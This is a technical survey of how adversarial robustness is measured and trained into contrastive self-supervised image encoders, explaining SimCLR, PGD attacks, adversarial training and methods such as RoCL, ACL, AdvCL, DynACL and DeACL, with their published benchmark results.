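# Measuring the adversarial robustness of contrastive self-supervised encoders

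## Contrastive learning, adversarial examples and what a robustness score contains

Contrastive self-supervised learning is a family of methods for training an image encoder without labels. An encoder is a neural network $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, called the image's representation or embedding, which usually contains a few hundred to a few thousand numbers. Users can then build a classifier, an image search or a depth estimator by training a small output layer on those vectors instead of a whole network on pixels.

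As with other image networks, an attacker who can compute an encoder's gradients can change an image too slightly for anyone to notice and still change its representation a lot. Since 2020, researchers have combined contrastive learning with adversarial training, a defence first developed for classifiers, to keep the representation nearly constant under such changes. Robustness is harder to measure for an encoder than for a classifier, because an encoder outputs a representation, which can't be right or wrong. Most published robustness scores therefore measure the encoder together with a classifier built on it, and they depend on how the tester built and attacked that classifier.

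### How SimCLR trains an encoder

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, the method on which the main adversarial variants build. For each image in a training batch of $N$ images, SimCLR makes two randomly altered copies, called augmented views, by cropping a random region and resizing it, distorting the colours and blurring. The two views of an image form a positive pair. Each view's negatives are the $2(N-1)$ views of the other images in the batch, so a batch of 8,192 images gives each view 16,382 negatives.

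The encoder turns each view into a representation, and a second, much smaller network $g$, the projection head, maps that representation to a vector $z$ of 128 numbers. The loss for a positive pair $(i,j)$ is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The temperature $\tau$ is a constant set by the experimenter. The denominator sums over every other view in the batch, both the positive and the negatives, so the fraction is the probability that a softmax classifier would assign to the correct partner. Chen and colleagues named this loss NT-Xent, for normalized temperature-scaled cross entropy.

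The smallest batch that works has two images, which gives each view one positive and two negatives. Suppose a view has similarity 0.8 to its partner and 0.3 and −0.2 to the negatives, and $\tau = 0.5$. Dividing by $\tau$ gives 1.6, 0.6 and −0.4, whose exponentials are 4.95, 1.82 and 0.67. The fraction is 4.95/7.44, or 0.665, and the loss is 0.41. If the similarity to the partner drops to 0.3, the same as the first negative, the fraction falls to 0.42 and the loss rises to 0.86. At a lower temperature of $\tau = 0.1$, the original similarities give a loss below 0.01, and only a negative with a similarity close to the positive's still has much effect. In Chen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a temperature of 0.1 worked better than 0.05, 0.5 or 1.

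The choice of views determines which shortcuts the encoder can use to match them. Crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours, so a network could match them by their colour histograms and learn little about objects. SimCLR therefore distorts the colours as well as cropping.

After training, SimCLR discards the projection head $g$ and keeps the encoder $f$. Classifiers built on $f(x)$ were more than ten percentage points more accurate than classifiers built on $g(f(x))$. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the loss makes the head drop information that differs between views, and they have some direct evidence. They rotated images during pretraining and then trained a small network to predict the rotation. The network was right 67.6% of the time from $f(x)$ and 25.6% of the time from $g(f(x))$, compared with 25% for guessing.

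The usual test of the encoder that remains is linear probing, or linear evaluation. The tester freezes the encoder, runs labelled images through it and trains a single linear layer on its outputs. This layer predicts the class with the largest entry in $Wf(x)+b$, and fitting $W$ and $b$ is the first step that uses class labels. Accuracy on held-out images serves as a proxy for the quality of the representation. SimCLR reached 69.3% on ImageNet in this test with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. A version four times as wide reached 76.5%, matching an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on labels from the start.

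### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier output a class they chose, and for every network they tried, they found changes that people could hardly see. Random noise is far less harmful. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images barely readable, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly. Changes fitted to the network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, made it misclassify all of them.

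A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave an explanation that does not require a deep network. If an attacker can shift each of the $n$ pixel values in a linear score $w^\top x$ by at most $\epsilon$, the best attack shifts every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight. This changes the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. The change therefore grows with the number of pixels even though the limit on each value stays fixed. An image from CIFAR-10, a common test set of small images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so with $\epsilon = 8/255$ the attack changes the score by about $96m$. Shifts of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and if all weights have the same absolute value, they typically change the score by less than $2m$.

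The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The attacker's perturbation $\delta$ must satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where the maximum norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. Digital images commonly store 255 steps of brightness per colour channel, so the usual budget of 8/255 allows eight steps up or down in each channel of each pixel. The budget is this small so that the correct label stays clear, and a picture of a cat still shows a cat after the change.

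Goodfellow and colleagues carried the linear attack over to neural networks by taking one step of size $\epsilon$ along the sign of the loss gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack, takes many smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

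The attack starts from a random point within the budget. At each step it computes how the loss $L$ of the network with weights $\theta$ depends on the pixels, moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and applies the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$, which clips any value outside the budget. With a step of 2 and a budget of 8, a pixel with an original value of 100 and a random start of 103 would go to 105, 107 and then 108, where it would stay if every later step also pushed it up. The formula contains the true class $y$, so an attack of this form needs a label as well as a network.

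### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

Mądry and colleagues turned the attack into a training method by writing the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the worst loss that an attacker can cause on one image, and the outer minimum is over the network's weights. In practice, the trainer runs PGD against the current network on each batch, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps on CIFAR-10, so each update needs about eight gradient computations instead of the one needed in ordinary training.

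PGD only approximates the inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses were close together, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that the search could miss isolated points with a much higher loss.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after a named attack. *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports both, as standard and robust testing accuracy, and so does most work since. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. The same network's robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 was 56.1% under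 the single-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20. A failed attack does not prove that no harmful perturbation exists, so each of these scores is an upper bound on the share of images that are safe within the budget. Later evaluations often use AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, to lower that bound.

### Why an encoder alone has no robust accuracy

All of this assumes a classifier. Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022) point out in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* that the success of an attack is clear-cut when there are classes, because the predicted class either changes or does not. An encoder outputs a vector, which an attack can change slightly or a lot, and nothing determines how large the change must be for the attack to count as successful.

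Suppose an attack moves an image's representation from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6). One user's classifier outputs "yes" when the first coordinate exceeds 0.5, so its output stays the same, but another user's classifier applies that threshold to the second coordinate, so its output flips. Only the second user sees an error, even though the encoder, image and perturbation are the same for both. The distance a representation moves is not enough to measure robustness either, because multiplying every representation by ten and dividing every linear classifier's weights by ten increases all distances tenfold without changing any prediction.

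Contrastive pretraining has its own kind of mistake, failing to match two views of the same image, and instance-wise attacks try to cause it. But whether a match fails depends on the other images in the batch, and the test uses a projection head that is discarded after pretraining. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, say that a model trained to tell individual images apart cannot classify them directly, so they add a linear layer before testing. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, write the resulting classifier as a linear head composed with a frozen encoder. They warn that robustness gained in pretraining may not carry over to classification, even when both tasks use images from the same distribution.

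Researchers attacked encoders through classifiers fitted to their frozen features before contrastive learning. Szegedy and colleagues fitted a car detector to the frozen features of a network with about a billion parameters, trained without labels on some ten million images from YouTube, and then attacked the network.

Kim and colleagues ran this kind of test on plain SimCLR. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 encoder with a linear head reached 91.25% clean accuracy and 0.63% robust accuracy at 8/255. With ordinary supervised training, the same architecture reached 92.82% and 0.00%. Contrastive pretraining alone gave almost no protection. However, the 0.63% measures the encoder and head together, so it does not show whether the attack moved the representations a long way or just far enough to cross a badly placed decision boundary.

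### The five choices behind a score

Robust accuracy for an encoder $f$ with a task head $c$ (the classifier or other output layer trained on the representation) is

$$R(f, c, A, y, D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,c(f(A(x))) = y(x)\,\big]$$

where $A(x)$ is the attacked version of the image and the bracket counts 1 if the equality holds and 0 if it does not. Each of the five arguments is a choice that the tester makes.

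1. The encoder $f$, with its architecture, its pretraining images and its pretraining loss.
2. The task head $c$ and the way it was trained. The tester may fit it on clean or on attacked images, and may freeze the encoder or let it change too.
3. The attack $A$, which covers the budget, the number of steps and the loss that the attack raises. Going from one step to twenty took more than ten points off the score of Mądry and colleagues' network.
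4. The labels $y$ that decide success. That same network misclassified 12.7% of the test images before anyone attacked them. Measured against the true classes, those images count as failures; measured against the network's own predictions on clean images, they count only if the attack changes the prediction.
5. The dataset or task $D$. Tasks without classes need a different measure in place of the bracket.

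The last choice, the task, can matter even when the damage is severe on every task. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked DINOv2, a public self-supervised encoder whose training relies on self-distillation rather than the loss above. They froze the encoder, gave it a separate head or readout for each task and ran PGD with 50 steps at a budget of only 3/255. Classification accuracy fell from 94.89% to 0.00%. In segmentation, the overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 79.26% to 10.50%, and the average precision of image retrieval fell from 84.46% to 0.46%. The attack raised the classification loss in the first case, a segmentation loss in the second and the distance between representations in the third. Of the five choices, only the encoder is the same in all three results, while the head or readout, the loss that the attack raises, the labels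 and the task all differ.

*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) notes that using a public encoder for many applications is now standard practice. Someone who downloads such an encoder keeps $f$ but replaces the head, the labels and usually the data, so the published robust accuracy was measured on a different system, and an image that fools one head may not fool another. Keeping the new head private does not prevent attacks, because attackers can work from the public weights alone. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) starts from the finding that adversarial examples made without any knowledge of the later task can still mislead the models built for it.

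## How adversarial training is added to contrastive learning

Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues defined it, needs a class label for every training image because its attack raises a classification loss. Contrastive pretraining doesn't use labels, so researchers had to find a different loss for the attack to raise. Since 2020 they have published several methods, all of which perturb an image to change the network's output and then train the network to undo that change. The methods differ in which version of the image they perturb, which vectors they compare and what else they train on. The effect of these choices on robust accuracy ranges from less than one point to thirty points.

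Unless noted otherwise, the results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Most use standard linear finetuning (SLF), which means training a linear classifier on clean images with the encoder frozen, then attacking the encoder and classifier together.

### Attacking the match between two views

Kim and colleagues replaced the class with the identity of the image. Their method, Robust Contrastive Learning (RoCL), makes two augmented views of an image, $t(x)$ and $t'(x)$, as SimCLR does. It then runs PGD on one of them:

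$$t(x)^{i+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(t(x)^{i} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{t(x)^i}\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}(t(x)^{i}, \{t'(x)\}, N))\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}$ takes a view, its positives and its negatives $N$, in that order, and gives the view's contrastive loss. The steps, which use no labels, make the view less similar to its partner relative to the views of other images. Kim and colleagues call this an instance-wise attack because, when it succeeds, the network matches the view with the wrong image.

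The attacked view $t(x)^{adv}$ then enters the training loss as an additional positive:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}(t(x), \{t'(x), t(x)^{adv}\}, N) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}(t(x)^{adv}, \{t'(x)\}, N)$$

The first term adds the exponentials of both positives inside the logarithm, so a high similarity to one positive can keep the loss low even when the similarity to the other is low. In the SimCLR example, the view had similarity 0.8 to its partner and similarities of 0.3 and −0.2 to two negatives, which gave a loss of 0.41 with $\tau = 0.5$. If an attack succeeds and the attacked view has a similarity of only −0.2 to the original view, adding it as a positive still lowers the loss to 0.37. The second term penalises this case. It starts from the attacked view and counts only the clean partner as a positive, so a similarity of −0.2 to that partner, with the same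 negatives, gives a loss of 1.55.

RoCL reached 83.71% clean accuracy and 40.27% robust accuracy, compared with 0.63% robust accuracy for plain SimCLR. In the same experiments, supervised adversarial training reached 81.63% clean accuracy and 44.50% robust accuracy. RoCL therefore achieved most of the robustness of supervised adversarial training without using labels, at least in this test.

The loss keeps the projected vector $g(f(t(x)))$ stable, but the classifier takes $f(x)$ as input. Suppose $f$ outputs two numbers and the projection head $g$ passes on only the first. An attack that flips the sign of the second number doesn't change the contrastive loss, but it changes the output of any task head that depends on that sign. The rotation experiment with SimCLR showed that trained projection heads do discard information, so this problem occurs in practice, although the size of the effect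 will vary between encoders.

Identity is also a poor substitute for class. In a batch of 512 CIFAR-10 images, each image shares its class with about 51 others. An attack that makes one cat image match another raises the contrastive loss but would not harm a cat classifier. The loss also contains no information about where the boundary between cats and dogs will lie, so an encoder can keep every image close to its own views and still place some images right next to that boundary.

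Kim and colleagues also varied the loss that the attack increases during training. They tested each version with the same PGD attack on the class predicted by the linear classifier.

| Loss raised by the training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 83.71% | 40.27% | 9.55% |
| Squared error | 88.35% | 40.12% | 7.88% |
| Manhattan distance | 84.40% | 21.05% | 1.65% |
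| Cosine similarity | 73.49% | 9.30% | 0.06% |

They conclude that the contrastive loss is the most effective of the four, but the evidence that it beats squared error is thin. At the usual budget the two differ by 0.15 points of robust accuracy, or 15 of the 10,000 test images, and squared error keeps 4.6 points more clean accuracy. Squared error only pushes a view away from its partner and ignores the other images, so the attack apparently doesn't need negatives to be useful in training. The other two losses reduced robust accuracy by half and by three quarters, although the choice of loss would look minor in a list of settings.

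### Separate statistics for clean and attacked images

Jiang and colleagues published a similar method in the same year, Adversarial Contrastive Learning (ACL), and compared three places to put the attack. The adversarial-to-adversarial variant perturbs both views so that their joint contrastive loss is as high as PGD can make it, and trains on the perturbed pair. The adversarial-to-standard variant perturbs one view and leaves its partner clean. The dual-stream variant trains on a clean pair and a perturbed pair together:

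$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\mathrm{NT}}(\tilde{x}_i, \tilde{x}_j;\, \theta, \theta_{bn}) + \alpha\, \ell_{\mathrm{NT}}(\tilde{x}_i + \delta_i, \tilde{x}_j + \delta_j;\, \theta, \theta_{bn}^{adv})$$

$\ell_{\mathrm{NT}}$ is the SimCLR loss, $\tilde{x}_i$ and $\tilde{x}_j$ are the two augmented views, and $\alpha$ is 1 by default. Both terms share the convolutional weights $\theta$ but not the batch normalisation parameters. Batch normalisation layers rescale each feature by its mean and spread over the batch. These differ between clean and attacked images, so Jiang and colleagues keep a separate set of parameters for each.

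They compared the variants by adversarial full finetuning (AFF), which means adversarial training of the whole network with labels, starting from the pretrained weights.

| Pretraining | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.90% | 49.36% |
| SimCLR, no attack | 81.57% | 49.97% |
| ACL, both views attacked | 78.68% | 50.12% |
| ACL, one view attacked | 80.82% | 52.11% |
| ACL, dual stream | 82.19% | 52.82% |

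Robust accuracy differs by at most 3.5 points across the table, probably because every network goes through the same labelled adversarial training after pretraining. Pretraining with both views attacked and no clean pair gave lower clean accuracy than no pretraining. Jiang and colleagues think requiring consistency only in the worst case degrades the features.

The normalisation layers had a much larger effect. When clean and attacked images shared one set of parameters, the dual-stream network fell to 73.15% clean and 40.10% robust accuracy, so pretraining made it worse than a network with random initial weights.

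When the encoder is frozen, its robust accuracy depends heavily on which set of parameters is used. Jiang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on clean images twice, using the same convolutional weights each time. The classifier reached 79.76% clean and 30.31% robust accuracy with the parameters for attacked images, and 91.02% and 0.20% with those for clean images. An ACL checkpoint therefore contains two encoders, only one of which is robust, and anyone who publishes a score for it has to state which one they tested.

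ACL has the same gap as RoCL between the projected vector and the representation. Both methods also perturb colour-distorted crops during training, whereas the test attack perturbs a whole photograph.

### Attacking the whole image

Fan and colleagues tried to remove this mismatch. Their method, AdvCL, keeps the two augmented views $v_1$ and $v_2$ clean and perturbs the original image $x$ as a third view:

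$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \ell_{\mathrm{CL}}(v_1, v_2, x + \delta)$$

The loss $\ell_{\mathrm{CL}}$ takes any number of views and sums a separate SimCLR term for every ordered pair. Because each pair has its own logarithm, a badly matched pair still adds a large term to the loss when other pairs match well, unlike in the first term of RoCL's loss.

AdvCL then adds a fourth view, $x_h$, which contains only the fine detail of the image. A Fourier transform splits the image into wave patterns, from broad (low-frequency) to fine (high-frequency). AdvCL deletes every pattern less than eight positions from the centre of the spectrum, where the broad ones lie, and transforms the rest back into an image. Fan and colleagues justify this view with earlier work, which found that much of a network's accuracy on new images comes from high frequencies and that attacks tend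 to concentrate their changes there.

The last ingredient is a substitute for classes. Fan and colleagues run the training images through another encoder, which SimCLR had trained on ImageNet, and group the resulting representations by $k$-means clustering. The number of an image's cluster, $k$, serves as its pseudo-label. The full objective is

$$\min_{\theta, \theta_c}\; \max_{\delta}\, \ell_{\mathrm{CL}}(v_1, v_2, x+\delta, x_h) + \lambda \max_{\delta'}\, \ell_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(c(f(x+\delta')), k\big)$$

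where $c$ is a linear classifier with weights $\theta_c$ and $\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss. Both maxima are over perturbations within the budget. In practice AdvCL uses five clusterings at once, with 2, 10, 50, 100 and 500 clusters, and one classifier for each. The second term acts on $f$ directly, without the projection head, and gives the encoder some boundaries to respect, though there is no guarantee that the clusters resemble the classes of a later task. Removing it lowers robust accuracy by 1.6 points.

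The ablation of views shows where most of the gain came from.

| Views in the contrastive loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One attacked crop, one clean crop | 77.07% | 42.12% |
| Two attacked crops | 73.12% | 42.48% |
| Two attacked crops, two clean crops | 74.22% | 43.51% |
| Attacked full image, two clean crops | 80.17% | 50.19% |
| The same, plus a low-frequency view | 79.83% | 49.51% |
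| The same, plus low- and high-frequency views | 80.14% | 50.03% |
| The same, plus a high-frequency view | 80.85% | 50.45% |

Attacking the full image gave a result almost seven points higher than the best result from attacking crops. Adding the high-frequency view gained another 0.26 points, or 26 test images. Fan and colleagues present both changes as beneficial, but the table gives strong evidence only for attacking the full image.

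Adding the full image does not improve robustness in every method, though. When Kim and colleagues attacked the original image in RoCL instead of an augmented view, robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 40.27% to 36.6%, while clean accuracy rose from 83.71% to 87.96%. At 16/255, robust accuracy rose from 9.55% to 11.78%. RoCL has a different loss and no pseudo-labels, and either difference could explain why the results disagree.

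### Weakening the augmentation during training

Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, traced the problem with crops to augmentation strength in general. Contrastive learning needs strong augmentation, because weakly altered views are too easy to match, but supervised adversarial training works best with weak augmentation, usually small shifts and horizontal flips. A method that combines the two has to use one setting for both.

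Luo and colleagues measured two kinds of damage on CIFAR-10, one of which is a gap between training and test images. They computed the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between two sets of samples, from the augmented training set to the plain test set. This distance was six times as large with contrastive augmentation as with supervised augmentation. Robustness around heavily altered crops may therefore not carry over to the images that an attacker will perturb.

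Contrastive augmentation also does damage by bringing some images from different classes too close together. If two such images differ by no more than 16/255 in any pixel value, an attack with a budget of 8/255 can move both to the midpoint between them, and no classifier can then get both right. In CIFAR-10, images from different classes always lie further apart than this under supervised augmentation, but the smallest distance is close to zero under contrastive augmentation. One likely cause is cropping, since crops from the white backgrounds of a bird photograph and a cat photograph can be identical.

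To find a compromise, Luo and colleagues varied the augmentation strength $s$ from 0 to 1. At $s = 1$ a crop may keep as little as 10% of the image's area, at 0.5 it keeps at least 55%, and at 0 only horizontal flips remain. The chance of a colour change also falls as $s$ decreases. They ran ACL at several fixed strengths and tested with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was 37.62% at $s = 1$ and 41.79% at $s = 0.5$, compared with 46.23% for supervised adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell as the augmentation got weaker, so no fixed strength was good for both clean and robust accuracy.

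Their method, DynACL, changes the strength during training instead:

$$s(t) = 1 - \left\lfloor \frac{t}{K} \right\rfloor \frac{K}{T}$$

Here $t$ is the current epoch, $T$ the total number of epochs and $K$ the length of one stage. With $T = 1000$ and $K = 50$, the strength falls in steps of 0.05 and ends at 0.05, where every crop covers at least 95.5% of the image. The two terms of the dual-stream loss change weight at the same time:

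$$\mathcal{L}(t) = (1 - w(t))\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clean}} + (1 + w(t))\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}, \qquad w(t) = \lambda\,(1 - s(t))$$

The clean and attacked pairs have equal weights at the start of training. With $\lambda = 2/3$, the clean pair's weight falls to 0.37 by the last stage and the attacked pair's rises to 1.63. The encoder therefore learns most of its features from strongly altered clean images and does more of its adversarial training on barely altered images.

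DynACL reached 45.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, 7.4 points more than ACL, but its clean accuracy was 77.41%, compared with 79.32% for ACL. DynACL also uses two training techniques from newer contrastive methods, but it still scored 44.92% without them, so the schedule accounts for nearly all of the gain. On a single graphics card, Luo and colleagues trained DynACL in 29.4 hours, compared with 32.7 for ACL and 105 for AdvCL.

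Luo and colleagues also support their augmentation schedule with a theorem. It gives an upper bound on the loss on test images, and one term in the bound grows with the distance between the augmented and original images. A larger upper bound permits a larger loss but doesn't force one, so the theorem doesn't establish their claim that very strong augmentation is guaranteed to perform poorly. The case for the schedule therefore rests on the experiments.

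DynACL still compares projected vectors, so an extended version, DynACL++, finishes with 25 epochs of adversarial training on cluster pseudo-labels from the encoder's own clean branch. DynACL++ reached 46.46%, and Luo and colleagues describe this as the first time a self-supervised method beat supervised adversarial training. The margin is 0.23 points, and the supervised network is 4.5 points ahead on clean images. On CIFAR-100, the supervised network also leads under AutoAttack, by 23.27% to 20.05%.

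### Distilling a finished encoder

The methods above teach the encoder useful features and robustness at the same time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, separated the two jobs. Their method, DeACL, begins with ordinary SimCLR pretraining and no attack, which yields an encoder $f_1$ that is accurate but fragile. After that, $f_1$ stays fixed as a teacher, and a second encoder $f_2$ learns to reproduce its representations under attack:

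$$\mathcal{L} = D\big(f_2(x), f_1(x)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(f_2(x^{adv}), f_2(x)\big)$$

$D$ is a loss that falls as the cosine similarity of its two arguments rises, and $\lambda$ is 2. The first term keeps the student's representation of a clean image close to the teacher's. The second keeps the student's representation of an attacked image close to its representation of the clean one. To find $x^{adv}$, DeACL runs five steps of PGD that push $f_2(x^{adv})$ away from the teacher's representation $f_1(x)$.

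The teacher's vector replaces the label, which makes many parts of contrastive learning unnecessary. SimCLR needs negatives because an encoder that gave every image the same output would match all its pairs perfectly. That would fail for the student, which has a different target for each image. Adding a contrastive term to the second stage lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.31% to 34.18%, and adding a projection head lowered it to 42.48%.

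Speed was another motive for separating self-supervised learning from adversarial training. Self-supervised learning needs perhaps ten times as many epochs as supervised learning, and each adversarial epoch takes perhaps seven times as long as an ordinary one. Doing both together therefore takes about 70 times as long as ordinary supervised training, compared with about 17 times for doing one after the other. Zhang and colleagues report that pretraining takes 0.45 GPU-days with DeACL, 2.65 with ACL, 3.18 with RoCL and 12.6 with AdvCL.

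Strong augmentation also hurt DeACL's second stage. Weak augmentation throughout gave the 45.31% reported above. Strongly augmenting only the clean images reduced the score to 34.47%, and strongly augmenting only the attacked images reduced it to 7.62%. This fits the results of Fan and colleagues and Luo and colleagues, in that training against attacks on heavily altered images prepares an encoder poorly for attacks on unaltered ones.

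DeACL's result makes the earlier comparisons harder to trust. Its attack increases a cosine loss, yet DeACL reached 53.95% robust accuracy under PGD, while a cosine loss left RoCL with 9.30% in Kim and colleagues' ablation. Cosine similarity alone therefore can't explain RoCL's low accuracy, which must come from combining it with the rest of RoCL.

The other result concerns weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights a little at every update. DeACL scored 34.77% under AutoAttack with a weight decay of 0.000001, the value RoCL and ACL use, and 45.31% with 0.0005, the usual value in supervised adversarial training. This 10.5-point difference is larger than DeACL's lead over ACL or AdvCL in the same paper. Zhang and colleagues concede that a similar search for better settings might improve the older methods too. Some of the progress from RoCL to DeACL may therefore come from better settings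 rather than better objectives.

DeACL also differs from the older methods in what it holds steady.

| Method | Image attacked in training | Vector held steady |
|---|---|---|
| RoCL | One augmented crop | Projected vector |
| ACL | Both augmented crops | Projected vector, with the normalisation for attacked images |
| AdvCL | Full image | Projected vector, plus the predicted pseudo-label |
| DynACL | Both crops, nearly whole images by the end | Projected vector, with the normalisation for attacked images |
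| DeACL | Weakly augmented image | Representation |

Since DeACL acts on the representation itself, nothing can slip past a projection head. A classifier on top can still fail. Suppose an attack moves the representation by at most a distance $r$. A linear classifier with weights $w_y$ and offset $b_y$ for the correct class then keeps its prediction if, for every other class $k$,

$$(w_y - w_k)^\top f(x) + b_y - b_k > \|w_y - w_k\|\, r$$

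The left side is the classifier's margin on the clean image, and the right side is the most the attack can reduce it. Pretraining makes $r$ small, at least for the training images and the perturbations that PGD found. The margin depends on the task and on a classifier that is trained after pretraining.

Cosine similarity can also make $r$ look smaller than it is. Two vectors of length 1 with a similarity of 0.95 are still $\sqrt{2 - 1.9} \approx 0.32$ apart, which is enough to cross any boundary closer to the image than that. If the attack also changes the length of the representation, which cosine similarity ignores, the distance can be larger.

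### Methods since 2024

Zhang, Tang and Cao (2024) built on DeACL in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Training via Diverse Augmented Queries and Self-Supervised Double Perturbation*. With a ResNet-34, a larger network than the one above, DeACL's robust accuracy was 75.59% on the training images but 56.55% on the test images. Their method, DAQ-SDP, tries to close this gap in two ways.

First, the method brings back strong augmentation. The student trains on weakly and strongly augmented images, both clean and attacked, with separate normalisation parameters for each of the four combinations. After training, it uses only the parameters for weakly augmented attacked images. Second, late in training, the method shifts the student's weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss before each update, so that the final encoder depends less on their exact values.

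With the ResNet-34, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 47.99% to 49.22%, and clean accuracy from 82.46% to 84.57%. This result is compatible with DeACL's finding that strong augmentation hurts, although Zhang, Tang and Cao present it as a challenge to that view. DeACL's experiment replaced the weakly augmented images with strongly augmented ones, while DAQ-SDP uses both. The benefit depends on the size of the network. With a ResNet-18, DAQ-SDP scored 45.12% under AutoAttack and DeACL 45.31%, a difference within the variation between runs. Zhang, Tang and Cao suspect that the smaller network lacks the capacity to fit the extra images.

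In the same experiments, Zhang, Tang and Cao also tested TARO, a 2023 method, within the DeACL framework. TARO uses a targeted training attack, which pushes the output towards a chosen target instead of just away from where it was. Clean accuracy rose by 1.8 points, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.99% to 45.68%. As in RoCL's ablation, changing the training attack altered the balance between the two scores, though by far less than the thirty points in that ablation.

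Some research in 2025 aimed to reduce the computation needed for training. In *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning*, Ghofrani and Jamshidi (2025) replaced the two views with sixteen crops of widely varying size per image and attacked each crop separately. Their loss has no negatives. It pulls each crop's projected vector towards the average over all crops, and another term prevents a constant output by penalizing duplication among the vector's entries. They combined this with "free" adversarial training, which computes the gradients for the pixels and the weights together and reuses each batch several times, three in this case.

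The resulting method, CF-AMC-SSL, reached 75.88% clean and 33.34% robust accuracy after 10 epochs, which took 97 minutes. In the same study, adversarially trained SimCLR reached 72.86% and 16.81% after 500 epochs, which took 934 minutes. That baseline is weak, since Kim and colleagues had reported 40.27% robust accuracy in 2020 for RoCL, a method of the same kind, with the same architecture, dataset, perturbation budget and number of PGD steps (20). CF-AMC-SSL is therefore a fast way to train a moderately robust encoder, but its robust accuracy is lower than RoCL's.

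*C-LEAD* (2025) and *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (2025) apply contrastive learning to adversarial defence more broadly. The second trains on partly labelled data, so its results are not directly comparable with those of methods that pretrain without labels.

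## What is trained on top of the encoder before the test

Most published scores for RoCL, ACL and their successors come from a linear classifier trained on clean images. Others come from adversarially retraining the whole network. The same encoder can score poorly on one test and well on the other. Researchers use three protocols, which RobustSSL, a public leaderboard for robust self-supervised encoders, lists as separate finetuning modes.

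Standard linear finetuning (SLF) keeps the encoder $f$ frozen and fits a linear classifier to clean images:

$$\min_{W,b}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(Wf(x)+b,\; y)\big]$$

This step adds no defense against attacks, so any robustness in the finished classifier must come from the encoder. A ResNet-18 encoder outputs 512 numbers per image, so a linear classifier for ten classes has 5,130 parameters. The tester trains only these and keeps the encoder's parameters, about eleven million, fixed.

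Adversarial linear finetuning (ALF) also keeps the encoder frozen, but trains the classifier on attacked images:

$$\min_{W,b}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(Wf(x+\delta)+b,\; y)\Big]$$

Kim and colleagues introduced this test for RoCL and called it robust linear evaluation. The score measures the encoder and its adversarially trained head together, and approximates the best accuracy any linear classifier could achieve on these representations under that attack.

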